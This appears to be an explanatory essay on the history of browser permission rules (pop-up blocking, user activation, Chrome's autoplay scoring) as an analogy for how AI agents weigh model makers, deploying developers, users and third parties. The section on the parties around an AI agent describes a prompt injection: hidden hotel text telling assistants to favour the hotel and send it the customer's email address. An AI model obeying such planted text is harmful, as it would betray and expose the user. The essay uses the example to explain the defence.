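# Browser permission policy history as a guide to mediating between AI agent principals

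## Browsers, sites, users and the parties an AI agent answers to

Browser permission policy is the set of rules a web browser uses to decide what a website may do on a person's computer or phone. When a browser loads a page, it also runs the page's code, usually JavaScript. That code can request things beyond the page itself, such as opening a second window, playing sound, reading the phone's location, or sending notifications after the person has left the site. Most of these requests are legitimate. A map, for example, needs the user's location to show where they are. But advertisers and scammers use the same functions, and a browser cannot reliably detect a site's motives. For more than two decades, browser makers have therefore written rules for answering these requests on users' behalf, measured the results, and revised the rules.

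AI agents now raise a similar problem. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks, such as opening web pages and filling in forms, rather than only answering questions. It receives demands from the company that trained the model, the business that deploys it, the person using it and the websites it reads. The history of browser permissions is a natural place to look for guidance because it is long and browser makers published figures on how their rules worked. How far it applies depends on how closely the parties on the web resemble those around an agent.

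### How a browser answers a request

A web page's code makes requests by calling named functions that the browser provides, such as one for getting the user's location and another for opening a window. The browser can therefore identify which site is making a request and exactly what it is requesting, but not why. It can respond in four ways.

A browser can allow a site's request outright, as it does when a page draws pictures or runs an animation. It can refuse outright, as current browsers do when a page loaded over an unencrypted connection requests the user's location, even if the user would agree to share it. It can ask the user through a permission prompt, a small box with a question such as whether the site may send notifications. Or it can allow the request within limits, for example by starting a video with the sound off or sharing the location for one visit only.

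The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), where browser makers and others agree technical standards for the web, advises designers to keep the prompt for exceptional cases. The reasoning, in W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2026), turns on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it. If a capability causes only mild annoyance, or a person can easily reverse its effects, the better course is to let the site go ahead and give the person a way to stop it. Sound is W3C's example. A page needs no permission to play it, since anyone can silence a noisy tab. (Browsers do hold back some sound by rules of their own, often until they register user activation, meaning a click, tap or key press on the page.)

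Prompts rank so low because people answer them badly. They often lack the context to judge a prompt, and repeated prompts tire them and lead them to answer out of habit. When designers can't give people what they need to decide well, W3C recommends changing the feature instead of asking. It also wants a refusal to look to the site like some other common situation, which makes it harder for the site to nag users who refuse.

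The browser records the state of each permission. W3C (2022) distinguished three states in a draft of its Permissions standard. "Granted" means that the site can use the feature, possibly without the browser asking the user again. "Denied" means that the site can't use it. "Prompt" means that the user has not given express permission, so the browser will either show a prompt or refuse without one if the site tries to use the feature. A page's code can check the state before trying. In an example from W3C, a news page shows local news if the location permission is granted, national news if it is denied, and a button for turning on local news if the state is "prompt".

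None of these states is reserved for a limited permission. A browser that lets a site use the user's location for one visit reports "granted" and later resets the state to "prompt". The standard handles this through the permission's lifetime, which is how long a grant lasts before it reverts to the default.

The prompt state gives browser makers considerable discretion. Under the 2022 draft, a browser may infer a user's intentions from explicit actions, from the combined behaviour of that user and other users, and from implicit signals the draft's editors had not anticipated. So if nearly everyone declines notifications from a site, a browser can block them without showing anybody a prompt and still comply with the standard.

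### Origins, and why permissions belong to them

A browser has to assign each permission to somebody, but it can't identify the company or person behind a page. It has only the page's address, so it assigns the permission to the address's origin, which is the combination of protocol, host name and port.

The host name matters because different people usually control different host names. The protocol matters because whoever runs a café's wireless network can rewrite a page sent over plain HTTP, whereas encrypted HTTPS lets the browser check that the page came from the named host. A permission that someone gave to the genuine page should not pass to a forgery. The port, a number that separates programs on one machine, matters because different people may run those programs. The rest of the address, such as the path to a particular page, does not affect the origin. A hotel's room list and contact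 page normally share an origin, while its booking pages under another host name have a separate one, even if the same staff maintain both.

Browsers store permissions per origin because a wider scope would give access to sites the person hadn't approved, and a narrower one would lead to tiresome repeated requests. If allowing one map site to use a person's location allowed every site to, the next site they opened would have it too. A permission limited to a single page would force the map site to request the location again whenever the person followed a link. Browsers also separate data by origin, so code from one origin ordinarily cannot read another's pages or stored data.

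Anyone can see how a one-time permission works at permission.site, a test page for browser permissions. When a visitor clicks the geolocation button and picks "Allow this time", the permission's state changes to granted. The grant also covers other pages of the same origin, including those in new tabs, and ends when the visitor closes all the origin's tabs. According to permission.site's *Demo instructions*, browsers differ on how long a grant lasts, and in some it can expire while those tabs are still open.

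However, an origin only roughly identifies a party. When a hosting service puts many customers' pages under one host name, those customers share an origin, so a visitor who trusts one trusts them all. A hotel chain with forty host names, by contrast, must request a visitor's location separately for each one. An origin also doesn't show whether a site is honest, since fraudulent sites have origins too.

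### Whose needs come first

Any rule for how a browser should answer sites depends on whose interests the browser should serve. Writers of web standards have long had a view on this, called the "priority of constituencies". *The Priority of Constituencies Needs a Rewrite* (Notarte, 2023) quotes an older wording from the HTML Design Principles, which advise standards writers in a conflict to "consider users over authors over implementors over specifiers over theoretical purity". Here, authors make web pages, implementors make browsers, and specifiers write the standards.

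W3C now states the rule more bluntly in the February 2026 edition of its design principles: "If a trade-off needs to be made, always put user needs above all." Web page authors rank below users, followed by "user agent implementors", specification writers and, last, theoretical purity. A user agent is software that deals with websites on a person's behalf, most commonly a browser. If a proposed change would save every browser maker a month of work but leave blind readers unable to use some pages, the browser makers should do the work under this ranking.

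The phrase "above all" overstates W3C's position, because W3C adds almost at once that the rule "isn't absolute". Users gain nothing from a feature that authors find too hard to use, and browser makers have limited engineering staff, so the needs of the groups ranked below users count partly because they eventually affect users. In the older text, a burden on users should count for more than a burden on authors, and so on down the list. That reading is more workable, since nearly every change to the web burdens someone.

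The rule's formal standing is modest. W3C's Technical Architecture Group, a committee that reviews the design of new web features, publishes the design principles as a Group Note, which W3C as a whole does not endorse. W3C's own operating principles also put users' needs first, even ahead of those of its members, who include the large browser companies. Neither document can force a browser maker to comply.

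The ranking puts sites above the companies that make browsers. It concerns whose needs should prevail when people design the web, and it gives sites no power over the browser. A site whose needs rank high still has to request the user's location, like any other site.

### The parties around an AI agent

Some of the parties that deal with an AI agent can do more than make requests of it. For example, a travel company might offer its customers a booking assistant that runs on a language model the company pays a model maker to use. A customer asks for a room in Lisbon for three nights in May, at under 150 euros a night, with free cancellation. The assistant opens several hotels' websites, reads their prices and conditions, and makes a proposal.

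This short exchange involves four parties. The model maker trained the model and set limits on how others may direct it, so the travel company could not, for example, use the assistant for card fraud. The travel company is the deploying developer. Before any customer arrived, it wrote standing instructions telling the assistant to keep to travel, list partner hotels first, and book nothing until the customer has confirmed. The customer is the user. The hotels are third parties, and the assistant has to read their pages but does not work for them.

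Model makers have published rules for these relations that separate principals from other parties. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines principals as those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The three kinds are Anthropic itself, the developers who deploy the model ("operators") and users. OpenAI divides control in much the same way, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications inside them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

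In Anthropic's scheme, people are developers or users according to their role in the conversation. An employee of the travel company who tests the assistant through the customer chat box is a user during the test. A programmer who builds an assistant for private use is both developer and user. Usually, though, the two are strangers, and the developer is not present. The travel company wrote its instructions weeks ago, nobody there is following the conversation, and the customer probably can't see the instructions.

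Besides the hotels, third parties as Anthropic defines them include other people in a conversation, other AI agents, and any document, search result or tool output the model receives. If a hotel uses its own agent to negotiate rates, that agent is a third party to the booking assistant. A hotel's email is still third-party material when the customer pastes it into the chat, so any orders in it carry no authority, unlike her own request.

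A website can contain sentences that look like orders. A hotel might put a line on its page, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants to recommend it above all others and to send it the customer's email address. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent will treat it as an instruction. The hotel is not a principal, so the assistant should not obey. The hotel's ordinary interests still deserve some regard, such as its interest in not receiving reservations under false names.

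### How the two sets of parties line up

Under the definition in W3C's *User Agents* (2026), an AI system that acts on websites for a person is a user agent, just as a browser is. The other parties correspond as follows.

| On the web | Around an AI agent | In the booking example |
|---|---|---|
| User | User | The customer |
| Browser | Agent | The booking assistant |
| Browser maker | Model maker | The company that trained the model |
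| Site | Third party | The hotels and their websites |
| No exact counterpart | Deploying developer | The travel company |

The developer who deploys an AI agent has no counterpart among the browser's parties, because a site never instructs the browser as a principal. The browser runs a site's code, but only inside the page. The code must make a request for anything beyond the page, and the browser answers it on the user's behalf.

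Suppose the travel company has no assistant yet and wants to tell its customers about special offers. Its website requests permission to send notifications, and the browser either asks the customer or refuses the request. Later the company deploys the assistant and instructs it to mention special offers at the end of every conversation. The assistant should do so without asking the customer for permission, provided the instruction is within the model maker's limits, because the company is now one of its principals. Both arrangements apply at once when the assistant's chat box is on the company's website. The customer's browser still treats the company as a site and won't share her location without permission, while the assistant follows the company's instructions.

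The travel company thus sells to the customer and also directs the software helping her buy. Often this does her no harm, because the company pays for the service and its rule about confirming bookings protects her. But if a partner hotel pays the company a commission and a cheaper room is available nearby, the instruction to list partners first works against what she wanted.

The closest browser equivalent of a deploying developer is probably the administrator who manages an office's computers. An administrator can set an employee's browser to give the firm's video-call site camera access without a prompt, and this is a true instruction to the browser. But the firm normally owns the computer and employs the person using it, whereas the travel company's customer is a member of the public using her own phone and spending her own money.

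## Late 1990s to 2019: Pop-up windows and the click as a sign of consent

Pop-up windows were one of the first features that browser makers restricted on a large scale. A page opens one by calling the browser's window.open function. Many are useful, such as a size chart in an online clothes shop. But advertisers took up the function in the 1990s, and by 2004 the main browsers had responded by letting a page open a window only right after the user clicks. This rule needs no permission prompt. Browser makers later applied versions of it to about thirty functions, so its faults matter well beyond advertising.

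### Advertising in its own window

Ethan Zuckerman wrote an early pop-up advert in the mid-1990s while working for Tripod.com, which hosted personal web pages. A car maker had complained that its banner appeared on a page about anal sex. A separate window kept the advert near the page without suggesting that the advertiser approved of it. Entrepreneur's *The Creator of the World's First Pop-Up Ad Apologizes for Everything* quotes the essay in which Zuckerman recalled this. He also apologised on American public radio, in WUWM's *Pop-Up Ad Man 'Fesses To An Internet 'Sin'* (2014).

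Other advertisers used the idea far more aggressively. X10 advertised its 80-dollar wireless camera with pop-unders, which are windows that open beneath the one in use. CBS News reported that people found the advert when they closed their browser and then had to close it as well. Websites accepted such adverts partly because the advertising market had slumped and many could sell only a fraction of their space.

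X10's site had 28.6 million visitors in May 2001, more than Amazon, according to E-Commerce Times' *X10.com Pops Up Past Amazon in Web Traffic*. But pop-ups and pop-unders supplied 95% of that traffic, and the count included everyone whose browser had opened the window, even if they never clicked on anything. Jupiter Media Metrix found that 73% of visitors left within 20 seconds and only 4.2% stayed longer than three minutes, as InternetNews' *Study* (2001) reported. Still, 4.2% was about 1.2 million people, which helps explain why advertisers kept buying a format that most people hated. Pop-ups grew from 1.4% of web adverts in December 2001 to 8.7% in July 2003, according to industry figures in Stanford University's *Dealing with Pop-ups* (2006).

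### Mozilla's change of August 2001

In 2001, Mozilla, the open-source project that later produced Firefox, already let users list domains whose pages could not open windows. Rob Ginda, writing as rginda, argued in *Disable window.open from onload and onunload*, an entry in Mozilla's public bug tracker, that such a list would grow too long to maintain as more sites adopted pop-ups, and that some listed sites would have good reasons to open other windows. Ginda wanted the browser to consider when a page tried to open a window instead, since most adverts opened as a page loaded or as the user left it.

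In Ginda's first version, the browser checked the name of the page function trying to open a window and refused if that function ran when the page loaded or the user left. A page could dodge this by setting a timer to open the window a moment later. Ginda's next version kept a yes-or-no record for each page, set to "yes" when the page finished loading and back to "no" when the user began to leave. The browser refused all windows while the record was "no" and always refused calls from timers.

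Mitchell Stoltz, a programmer at Netscape, finished the work and announced it on 31 August in *Better Popup Window Blocking has arrived* (Stoltz, 2001). The announcement described "a little hack" that stopped windows opened by code that runs when a page loads or when the user leaves it, by timers, and by top-level scripts, which run as the browser reads the page. A page could still open a window in response to a mouse click. Stoltz expected the change to stop 99% of pop-up and pop-under adverts. The feature was experimental, and users had to add a line to a settings file by hand to turn it on.

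In the bug tracker, Stoltz predicted that the change would work "until the advertisers get wise to it", and that they would then open windows when the mouse moved over something. He also wanted users to be able to switch the blocking off, "because Netscape will probably want it off". Netscape built its own browser from Mozilla's code. In August 2002, at least a year after Mozilla's programmers had a working way to block pop-ups, Slashdot's *No Pop-up Blocking in Netscape 7.0* reported that the new version came without the feature.

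### Windows that people wanted

The change also blocked some windows that people wanted. On weather.com, visitors who typed in their postcode got no local forecast, because the page tried to open a window first and its code failed when the browser blocked it. In some programs that used Mozilla's engine, students couldn't open CollegeClub's login window. If someone pressed Stop while a page was loading, the page never reached its "finished" state, so no click on it could open a window until the user reloaded it.

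Slow pages caused the most trouble. Until a page finished loading, the browser blocked new windows even when the user had clicked a link to open one. jruderman reported the fault in *window.open() in onclick, click anchor with new window target, etc*. On one games site, people who clicked too soon got a message that their computer was low on memory. Another user couldn't reach a site's main content until the browser gave up on a single missing picture. Mozilla's volunteers merged more than forty duplicate reports into jruderman's over three years.

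One proposed fix was to allow a window if the user had pressed the mouse button less than a second earlier. Others objected that a user scrolling up and down a half-loaded page would keep restarting that period, which could let an advert open a window. The proposer replied that the gap between a real click and the resulting call to open a window was tiny, so the limit could be a fraction of a second. Mozilla's programmers fixed most of the problem another way in September 2004, but the idea of a short period after each click returned fifteen years later as the basis of the modern rule.

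### Blocking by default

Most people still had no blocker. Forrester Research estimated that about 15% of consumers had one in 2002, and an advertising firm estimated about 20% in 2004, according to eWeek. Microsoft then turned one on for everyone who installed Service Pack 2, a free Windows XP update that included a new version of Internet Explorer, the most widely used browser at the time.

Microsoft's programmers started from the premise that "Users almost never want to see pop-ups", as one of them wrote in *XP SP2 RC1*, and then looked for exceptions. Stockbrokers' sites used small windows to define trading terms, and clothes shops used them for sizing charts. Since people clicked to open these, the browser would let each click open one window. This also stopped cascades, in which each pop-up opened another.

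Microsoft's *Fine-Tune Your Web Site for Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) explained the pop-up rules to website owners. A page had to open a window directly in response to a click. If the page fetched data first, Internet Explorer might block the window even though the user had clicked. When the browser blocked a window, the page's code received an empty value in its place, and the user saw the Information Bar, a strip across the top of the page from which they could open the window. Users could also put trusted sites on an allow list, and by default the blocker did not apply to pages on a company's internal network.

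Firefox 1.0, released on 9 November 2004, also blocked pop-ups by default. In its press release, Mozilla (2004) promised a blocker that "lets users-not websites-decide" when pop-ups appear. In practice, users rarely made that decision themselves, because the browser based it on their ordinary clicks.

### Why the rule worked without a prompt

A permission prompt would have been little better than the advert, since the prompt would itself be an unwanted box. Browsers could do without one because people who want a new window usually click something to open it. In 2001 most pop-up adverts opened without a click, because nothing yet forced advertisers to wait for one, so clicks distinguished wanted windows from adverts quite well. An Internet Explorer programmer wrote in Microsoft's *on pop-ups* that the blocker's only information by default was whether the user had clicked something that led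 to the window.

Mistakes also did little harm. If the browser blocked a sizing chart, the user could open it from the Information Bar, and if it let an advert through, the user could close it. Honest sites could adapt by moving the call to window.open into the code that ran on a click, usually a small change.

Microsoft kept the details of its rule private. When a customer asked for a full description so that its own pop-ups would get through, Microsoft programmer Raymond Chen explained the refusal in a post for Microsoft (2007). He argued that somebody would exploit a gap in the description, then object when Microsoft tried to close it, because the description had allowed it. Chen gave only the guiding principle that a pop-up may follow "an explicit user input".

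### Adverts that waited for a click

Advertisers could exploit that principle without knowing the details. In *Avoiding the Latest Pop-Up Whacks*, published in October 2004, Rapoza (2004) complained of pop-ups in every browser he used, including Firefox and Internet Explorer with the new service pack. The new adverts opened when a visitor clicked a link, alongside the page the visitor had requested. The latest version of Firefox stopped them on the sites Rapoza tried, but Mozilla 1.7.3 had no easy way to block them.

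Internet Explorer users could raise the blocker's filter to "High". Microsoft's *windows xp sp2 rc2* describes a test version in which that setting also blocked windows that followed a real click. It therefore blocked the sizing charts along with the adverts, and abandoned the distinction on which the rule depended.

Sites could also get around the restrictions that browsers placed on JavaScript by using plug-ins, add-on programs such as Flash and Java that ran inside web pages and could open windows themselves. *Blocking popups in FireFox* (Brockmeier, 2005) described an extension that blocked windows opened by plug-ins or by any kind of click, and users complained that it blocked windows they had requested. Brockmeier also found a site that drew its "pop-up" inside the page, over the text, so rules about windows did not apply to it.

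### Chrome's penalties for whole sites

By 2017 some site owners were designing pages to trick visitors into clicking. According to Google's Chromium Blog (2017), one in five feedback reports from desktop Chrome users mentioned unwanted content. The blog's examples included a link to another site disguised as a video's play button, a close button that opened more windows, and an invisible layer over the whole page that caught every click.

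Chrome could detect some tricks automatically. On certain pages, clicking a link opened the right page in a new tab while the old tab switched to an advert. Chrome 68, released in 2018, blocked the switch and displayed a notice. Fake buttons were harder to detect automatically, because the browser registers a click on a fake play button like any other click.

Google dealt with such tricks by considering a site's record. From January 2018, Chrome's pop-up blocker blocked all new windows and tabs on sites where Google had found these tricks and the owners had not removed them within 30 days. Google examines a sample of a site's pages and assigns the site a status. If the status is "Failing", Google emails the site's registered owners at least 30 days before the penalty begins, and they can fix the pages and ask for a review. The sample may not include every violation, so owners have to look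 for others themselves.

The penalty proved too weak. In November 2018, *Further protections from harmful ad experiences on the web* (Sekhar, 2018) reported that more than half of abusive experiences were still getting past Chrome's protections, nearly all of them involving misleading adverts. A site that loses its pop-ups can still earn money from a false close button inside the page. So from Chrome 71, in December 2018, the browser removed every advert from sites that had been failing for more than 30 days, though users could turn this off in the settings.

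Penalties of this kind can deter sites in a way that the click rule can't. Under the click rule, a site lost nothing when a trick failed, but a site that loses all its advertising may lose most of its income. A penalized site also loses its useful windows, even when the user really did click to open them. The penalties also require someone to judge the sites, and here that was Google, which earns most of its money from advertising.

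### User Activation v2

While advertisers were learning to open pop-ups using clicks meant for something else, browser makers were applying the click rule to other functions, including fullscreen display, phone vibration and autoplaying video. About thirty functions in Chrome depended on the rule when *A frame-hierarchy based model to track active user interaction*, the design document for a new system, was written. Each browser had added its own functions over many years, and the browsers behaved differently in all but the simplest cases.

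Chrome used to try to track which code a click had set off. The click produced a token, which the browser passed along to that code, and the page needed the token to open a window. The token often got lost on the way. A page that used one timer to wait a tenth of a second after a click could usually open its window, but splitting the same delay between two timers in a row failed in every browser that Ahmed and Medley tested in *Making user activation consistent across APIs*.

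With User Activation v2, adopted in version 72 in early 2019, Chrome stopped trying to trace causes. The browser now records only that the user acted on the page and how long ago. It keeps two yes-or-no values, or bits, for each page and each frame (a page embedded in another page).

- The sticky bit records whether the user has ever acted there. It turns on at the first click, tap or key press and stays on for as long as the page exists.
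- The transient bit records whether the user has acted there recently. It turns on at every click, tap or key press. It turns off after a fixed time, or sooner if the page calls a function that uses the activation up.

A swipe turns on neither bit. Nor does a click that the page's own code generates, because the browser marks such clicks as untrusted.

The system is now in *User interaction*, part of the HTML Standard, which is maintained by WHATWG, a group led by browser makers. The browser derives both bits from a single number, the time *a* of the user's latest action. If *t* is the present time and *d* is how long an activation lasts, the sticky bit is on when *t* ≥ *a*, and the transient bit is on when *a* ≤ *t* < *a* + *d*. Before any action, *a* is plus infinity, so both bits are off. When a function uses up the activation, the browser sets *a* to minus infinity, which turns the transient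 bit off but leaves the sticky bit on, because *t* is now later than both *a* and *a* + *d*.

A click inside a frame activates that frame, the pages that contain it, and any frames within it that share its origin. But when one of them uses up the click, the browser turns off the transient bit everywhere on the page. Otherwise, a site could nest twenty frames inside each other and open twenty windows from one click.

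Functions fall into three classes according to what they require. The examples are those in the design document.

| Class | Bit that must be on | Uses up the activation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient activation-consuming | Transient | Yes | Opening a window |
| Transient activation-gated | Transient | No | Going fullscreen |
| Sticky activation-gated | Sticky | No | Autoplaying video |

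For autoplay with sound, Chrome also consults an engagement score, a number based on the user's past activity on the site.

### How long a click lasts

The main browsers now let a page open a pop-up for up to five seconds after a click. Ahmed and Medley gave the limit as about a second, the longest delay that most browsers had allowed until then. Text/plain's *Browser Basics User Gestures* (2020), rechecked in June 2025, puts Chrome's limit at five seconds as of February 2019. Rousso's *increase transient activation duration to 5s* (2022) proposed the same limit for Safari's engine, to match other browsers, and the engine adopted it that year. A test in the Firefox source code also assumes five seconds. WHATWG doesn't fix a number but expects "at most a few seconds", so that the user has a chance of connecting the window with the click.

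Some time limit is unavoidable, as Ahmed (2019) argued while conceding that a timer is not ideal. Without one, a malicious page could use a click to open a window hours later. A comment in the code of Chromium (2017), the open-source project on which Chrome is built, explains that five seconds is long enough for a page to get an answer from a server over a very slow connection, but short enough that a click doesn't still count on a page nobody is attending to. But if a user presses a button to share a large photo and the download takes eight seconds, the browser refuses to share it. WebKit's *The User Activation API* offers no solution to this problem.

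Suppose a user clicks once on a page that then tries three times to open a window.

| Time after the click | What happens | Transient bit afterwards | Sticky bit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The user clicks | On | On |
| 0.9 seconds | The page calls window.open and a window appears | Off | On |
| 1 second | The page calls window.open again and the browser refuses | Off | On |
| 6 seconds | The page calls window.open again and the browser refuses | Off | On |

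The call at one second fails because the earlier window used up the click. The call at six seconds would fail even if the page had opened no earlier window, because the click expired at five seconds. The page could still start a video that needed only the sticky bit. If the user had clicked twice before the first call, the browser would have merged the clicks into one activation, good for one window.

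### What a click proves

At one second in this example, the browser can detect that a person recently pressed something on the page, but not what they thought they were pressing, because the site controls both the button's appearance and the code that runs when it is clicked. A real play button and a false one set the same bits. Even the presence of a person is less certain when an AI agent is operating the browser. The old tokens would not have exposed a false button either, since the click did cause the advert to open. But the new system requires less, and a page can use a click on its menu to open an unrelated window.

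Text/plain calls the click requirement one of the weakest protections against abuse, though the simplest to build. It says that after a single click in Chrome, a page can open a window and may also be able to write to the clipboard or read a username and password that the browser's password manager has filled in. In the worst case, a site asks the visitor to hold down the Enter key, then opens another site's page in a pop-up, where the held key activates a button such as "Confirm that transaction".

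An advert in a new window wastes only a second or two of the user's time, so a browser can reasonably infer consent to it from an ambiguous click. Browsers are more cautious with payments and treat the click only as a condition for asking the user. In Safari, a page uses up a click when it calls the function that starts a payment or the one that requests permission to send notifications, and in both cases the browser then shows the user its own dialog box. A misleading button can bring up the box, but the user still has to agree to the request shown there.

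## 2017–2018: Engagement scores decide which sites may play sound

The pop-up rule depends on what a person has just done on a page. Google's rule for sound also considers what the person did on earlier visits. Since April 2018, Chrome has stopped most pages from playing sound until the user clicks something, but it uses an engagement score to identify and exempt sites where that user regularly listens. Google reported that the rule blocked about half of unwanted autoplays. The rule also silenced many web games, and Google had to withdraw that part and try again seven months later.

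### A score for attention

Chrome already kept a general engagement score for each site. According to Chromium's *Site Engagement*, each origin has a score from 0 to 100. The score rises when the user scrolls, clicks or types on the site, opens it by typing its address or choosing a bookmark, or adds it to the home screen. Playing media raises it slightly. A daily limit on gains prevents a new site from reaching the top score in one day, and the score starts to fall after a period without activity.

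According to a comment in Chromium's code, the browser lowers the score at each decay period by multiplying it by a fixed proportion and then subtracting a fixed number of points. The marketing blog Dejan lists values copied from the source code, including a proportion of 0.984, a deduction of zero and a period of two hours, so a score of 50 would drop to 49.2 in one period. In the same list, a site can gain at most 15 points a day. A direct visit earns 1.5 points, user input 0.6, and media playing in view 0.06.

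At first, scores also fell while people were not using Chrome, so a long holiday lowered the score of every site they liked. A programmer, dominickn, corrected this in *Prevent site engagement scores from decaying when Chrome isn't in use*. The scores stay on one device, and Chrome deletes them when the user clears the browsing history.

Chromium's developers meant the general score for jobs such as choosing which background tabs to drop from memory and how much storage to give each site. Chrome later used it to limit push messages too. The developers also listed video autoplay as a possible use, but the score is a poor guide to whether someone wants a site to play sound. A newspaper's website will score high with someone who reads it for an hour every morning, even if that person hates its videos. For autoplay, Chrome got a separate score that counts only listening and watching.

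### How the Media Engagement Index works

The Media Engagement Index (MEI) is roughly the share of a person's visits to an origin during which they played something with sound. Beaufort, in *Autoplay policy in Chrome*, gives four conditions for a playback to count:

- It lasts more than seven seconds.
- It has sound, and the sound is on.
- The tab is active.
- If it is a video, it is larger than 200×140 pixels.

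The third condition doesn't match the code, although a Google engineer repeated it when Park (2025) asked how the score worked, in *Question about MEI Pre-seeding behavior and muted autoplay policy*. Two automated tests in Chromium (2017) with "VisibilityNotRequired" in their names check that the seven-second timer keeps running after the user hides the tab. So a radio station playing in a background tab apparently earns credit like any other playback.

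In the visit-counting code in Chromium (2017), a visit to an origin can include many pages and ends when the user closes the tabs involved or moves to another site. The code counts at most one playback per visit, so ten songs played in one visit count once. When Chrome restarts and reopens old tabs, those tabs count as visits only if they play something. Without this rule, every restart would lower the score of a site that the user had merely left open.

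The formula is in the scoring code of Chromium (2017). If *p* is the number of visits with a playback and *v* the number of all visits, then

MEI = *p* / max(*v*, 20)

A site's score lies between 0 and 1. It becomes "high" at 0.3 and stays high until it falls below 0.2. On desktop computers, a site with a high score may autoplay with sound.

| Visits | Visits with a playback | Score | Does the score allow autoplay? |
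|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5/20 = 0.25 | No |
| 6 | 6 | 6/20 = 0.30 | Yes |
| 20 | 6 | 6/20 = 0.30 | Yes |
| 40 | 10 | 10/40 = 0.25 | Only if it was already high |
| 40 | 7 | 7/40 = 0.175 | No |

The minimum of 20 in the denominator prevents a single playback on a first visit from producing a perfect score. It also lets Chrome decide early, because a site with six playbacks in six visits would still score 0.30 at its twentieth visit even if the user never played anything there again. The gap between the two thresholds keeps a site near the borderline from gaining and losing its permission every few days, which would confuse users and the site's developers.

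These three constants are the same in an older copy of the file in Chromium (2017) and in Chromium's *media_engagement_score.cc* (2017) as released with version 139 in 2025. They are only defaults, and the code lets Google try other values on some users. The current version also deletes a site's record 90 days after its last update.

Google's public descriptions make the test sound stricter than it is. *Improving Autoplay in Chrome*, the launch announcement, says Chrome enables autoplay on sites where the user plays media with sound "during most of your visits". Under the formula, a site can gain permission if the user plays media with sound on three visits in ten, and keep it at two in ten.

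### The accuracy Google wanted

Chromium's *Autoplay* lists other ways besides the MEI for a site to get permission. Any page may autoplay a video that is muted or has no sound. A page may also play sound once the user has clicked or tapped on the site during the current stretch of browsing (the sticky bit records this for each page). On a phone, it may also play sound if the user has added the site to the home screen. In Beaufort's example, people arrive at the front page of a local news site and click through to an article, and that click allows the article's video to start with sound. On a news site that people reach from a social media link, the video can't start with sound unless they often watch videos there.

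Chromium's *Autoplay Policy Design Rationale* says that for 99% of users, Chrome should be right 95% of the time about whether they want sound before they have clicked anything. When Chrome is wrong, users should be able to correct it on the page itself 99% of the time, for example with a play button. Sound would then match expectations in 95% of browsing sessions, and users would adjust it on the page in another 4.95%. In the remaining 0.05%, or one session in 2,000, they would leave or have to use Chrome's own controls.

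Under the principles behind the policy, the browser sets the rules, because sites gain from playing video whether or not people want it and would use any function that let them. But when Chrome blocks a sound, it must tell the site, which can then display a play button or choose a silent advert. The site may also ask the user for a click, since it can explain on the page what the click will do. Chrome has to accept any click as permission, because it can't tell which parts of a page are play buttons.

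Chrome tells a site immediately when it blocks playback, so the site can cover the page with a request to click. This goes against W3C's advice to disguise refusals so that sites can't nag. Google accepted this because, without that notice, a page would show a pause button over a video that wasn't playing.

For a similar reason, Chrome blocks the sound instead of muting it. A muted video keeps running, so the viewer misses the beginning, and the page can detect the muting only after the video has started. Muting also takes more processing power, and some functions that make sound have no mute setting. Google rejected a permission prompt because most pages would also have their own play button, and users would not know which to click or would have to click both.

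Chromium's developers did not expect autoplay to die out as unrequested pop-ups had, because many people want a video site to start playing when they open it. Tastes also differ among visitors to the same site, so a fixed list of approved sites would be wrong for some of them. Google therefore had Chrome learn from each user separately and exempted no site. A user's explicit choice still overrides the prediction, so a site muted in Chrome's settings, an option added in January 2018, stays muted.

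### Passing permission to an embedded frame

Much of the sound on the web comes from embedded frames. A film review may contain a trailer from a video service and an advert from a third company. If permission to play sound extended automatically to everything on the page, a click on the review would also let the advert play sound.

Chrome therefore treats frames according to their origin. A frame from the same origin as the page shares the page's permission to autoplay sound. A frame from another origin can autoplay only silent video, unless the page's author adds the attribute allow="autoplay" to the code that embeds it. A page can pass on only a permission it already has, so on a blog that isn't allowed to autoplay sound, the attribute does nothing until the visitor clicks.

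In Beaufort's example, a visitor's clicks on the way to a review give a film blog permission to play sound, but the embedded trailer stays silent unless the blog passes that permission to the trailer's frame. The blog's owner is therefore responsible for the sound and has to choose which frames may play it. This also helps websites that host other people's games. They can add the attribute that passes permission to the game's frame, ask the visitor for a click before loading the game, and get sound without changing the game's code.

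### What happened in April and May 2018

Google announced the policy in September 2017 and started to enforce it with Chrome 66 in April 2018. By 15 May, Chromium reported that the policy was blocking roughly half of unwanted autoplays. Google had noticed earlier that people paused or muted a significant number of autoplays, or closed the tab, within six seconds. It may have counted those autoplays as unwanted, but it published no definition.

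Half is a useful reduction for a rule that works without prompting the user, but the figure can't be compared with the 95% target. The target covers mistakes in both directions, and Google published no figure for the autoplays that Chrome blocked but users wanted. There were evidently quite a few, since the design rationale says that users went on to play "a significant portion" of what Chrome had blocked.

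The trouble came from the Web Audio API, which lets a page generate and mix sounds as it runs. Games use it for music and short sound effects. A page first creates an AudioContext, the object through which all its sounds pass, and many games did this while loading. Under the new policy, a context created before the first click started in a suspended state and stayed suspended until the page's code called resume(). Older games never called this function because they had never needed to, so they stayed silent even after the player clicked "Start".

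The change also blocked sound that users had asked for. A web developer commenting on *Chrome’s web audio change is bad news* (Holovaty, 2018) wrote that the change broke even games that had always waited for a click before playing anything. Holovaty's company, Soundslice, sells software that plays recordings in time with sheet music. That software lost its sound too, and the company found out from a customer.

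Android Police collected other complaints from early May. The game designer Bennett Foddy wrote that the policy would silence nearly every game made with three popular tools. An artist considered taking down two websites because almost all the work on them had stopped functioning. According to Chromium, Google withdrew the Web Audio part about a week after launch. Google admitted that it had not communicated the change effectively, but left the rule for ordinary video and audio in place. The Web Audio rule was due back in October with Chrome 70 but returned in December with Chrome 71.

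### Works that nobody could update

Foddy's main objection was that much of the web's art and many of its games no longer have anyone to maintain them. A student's game from 2014 won't get the line of code that a company can add to its website.

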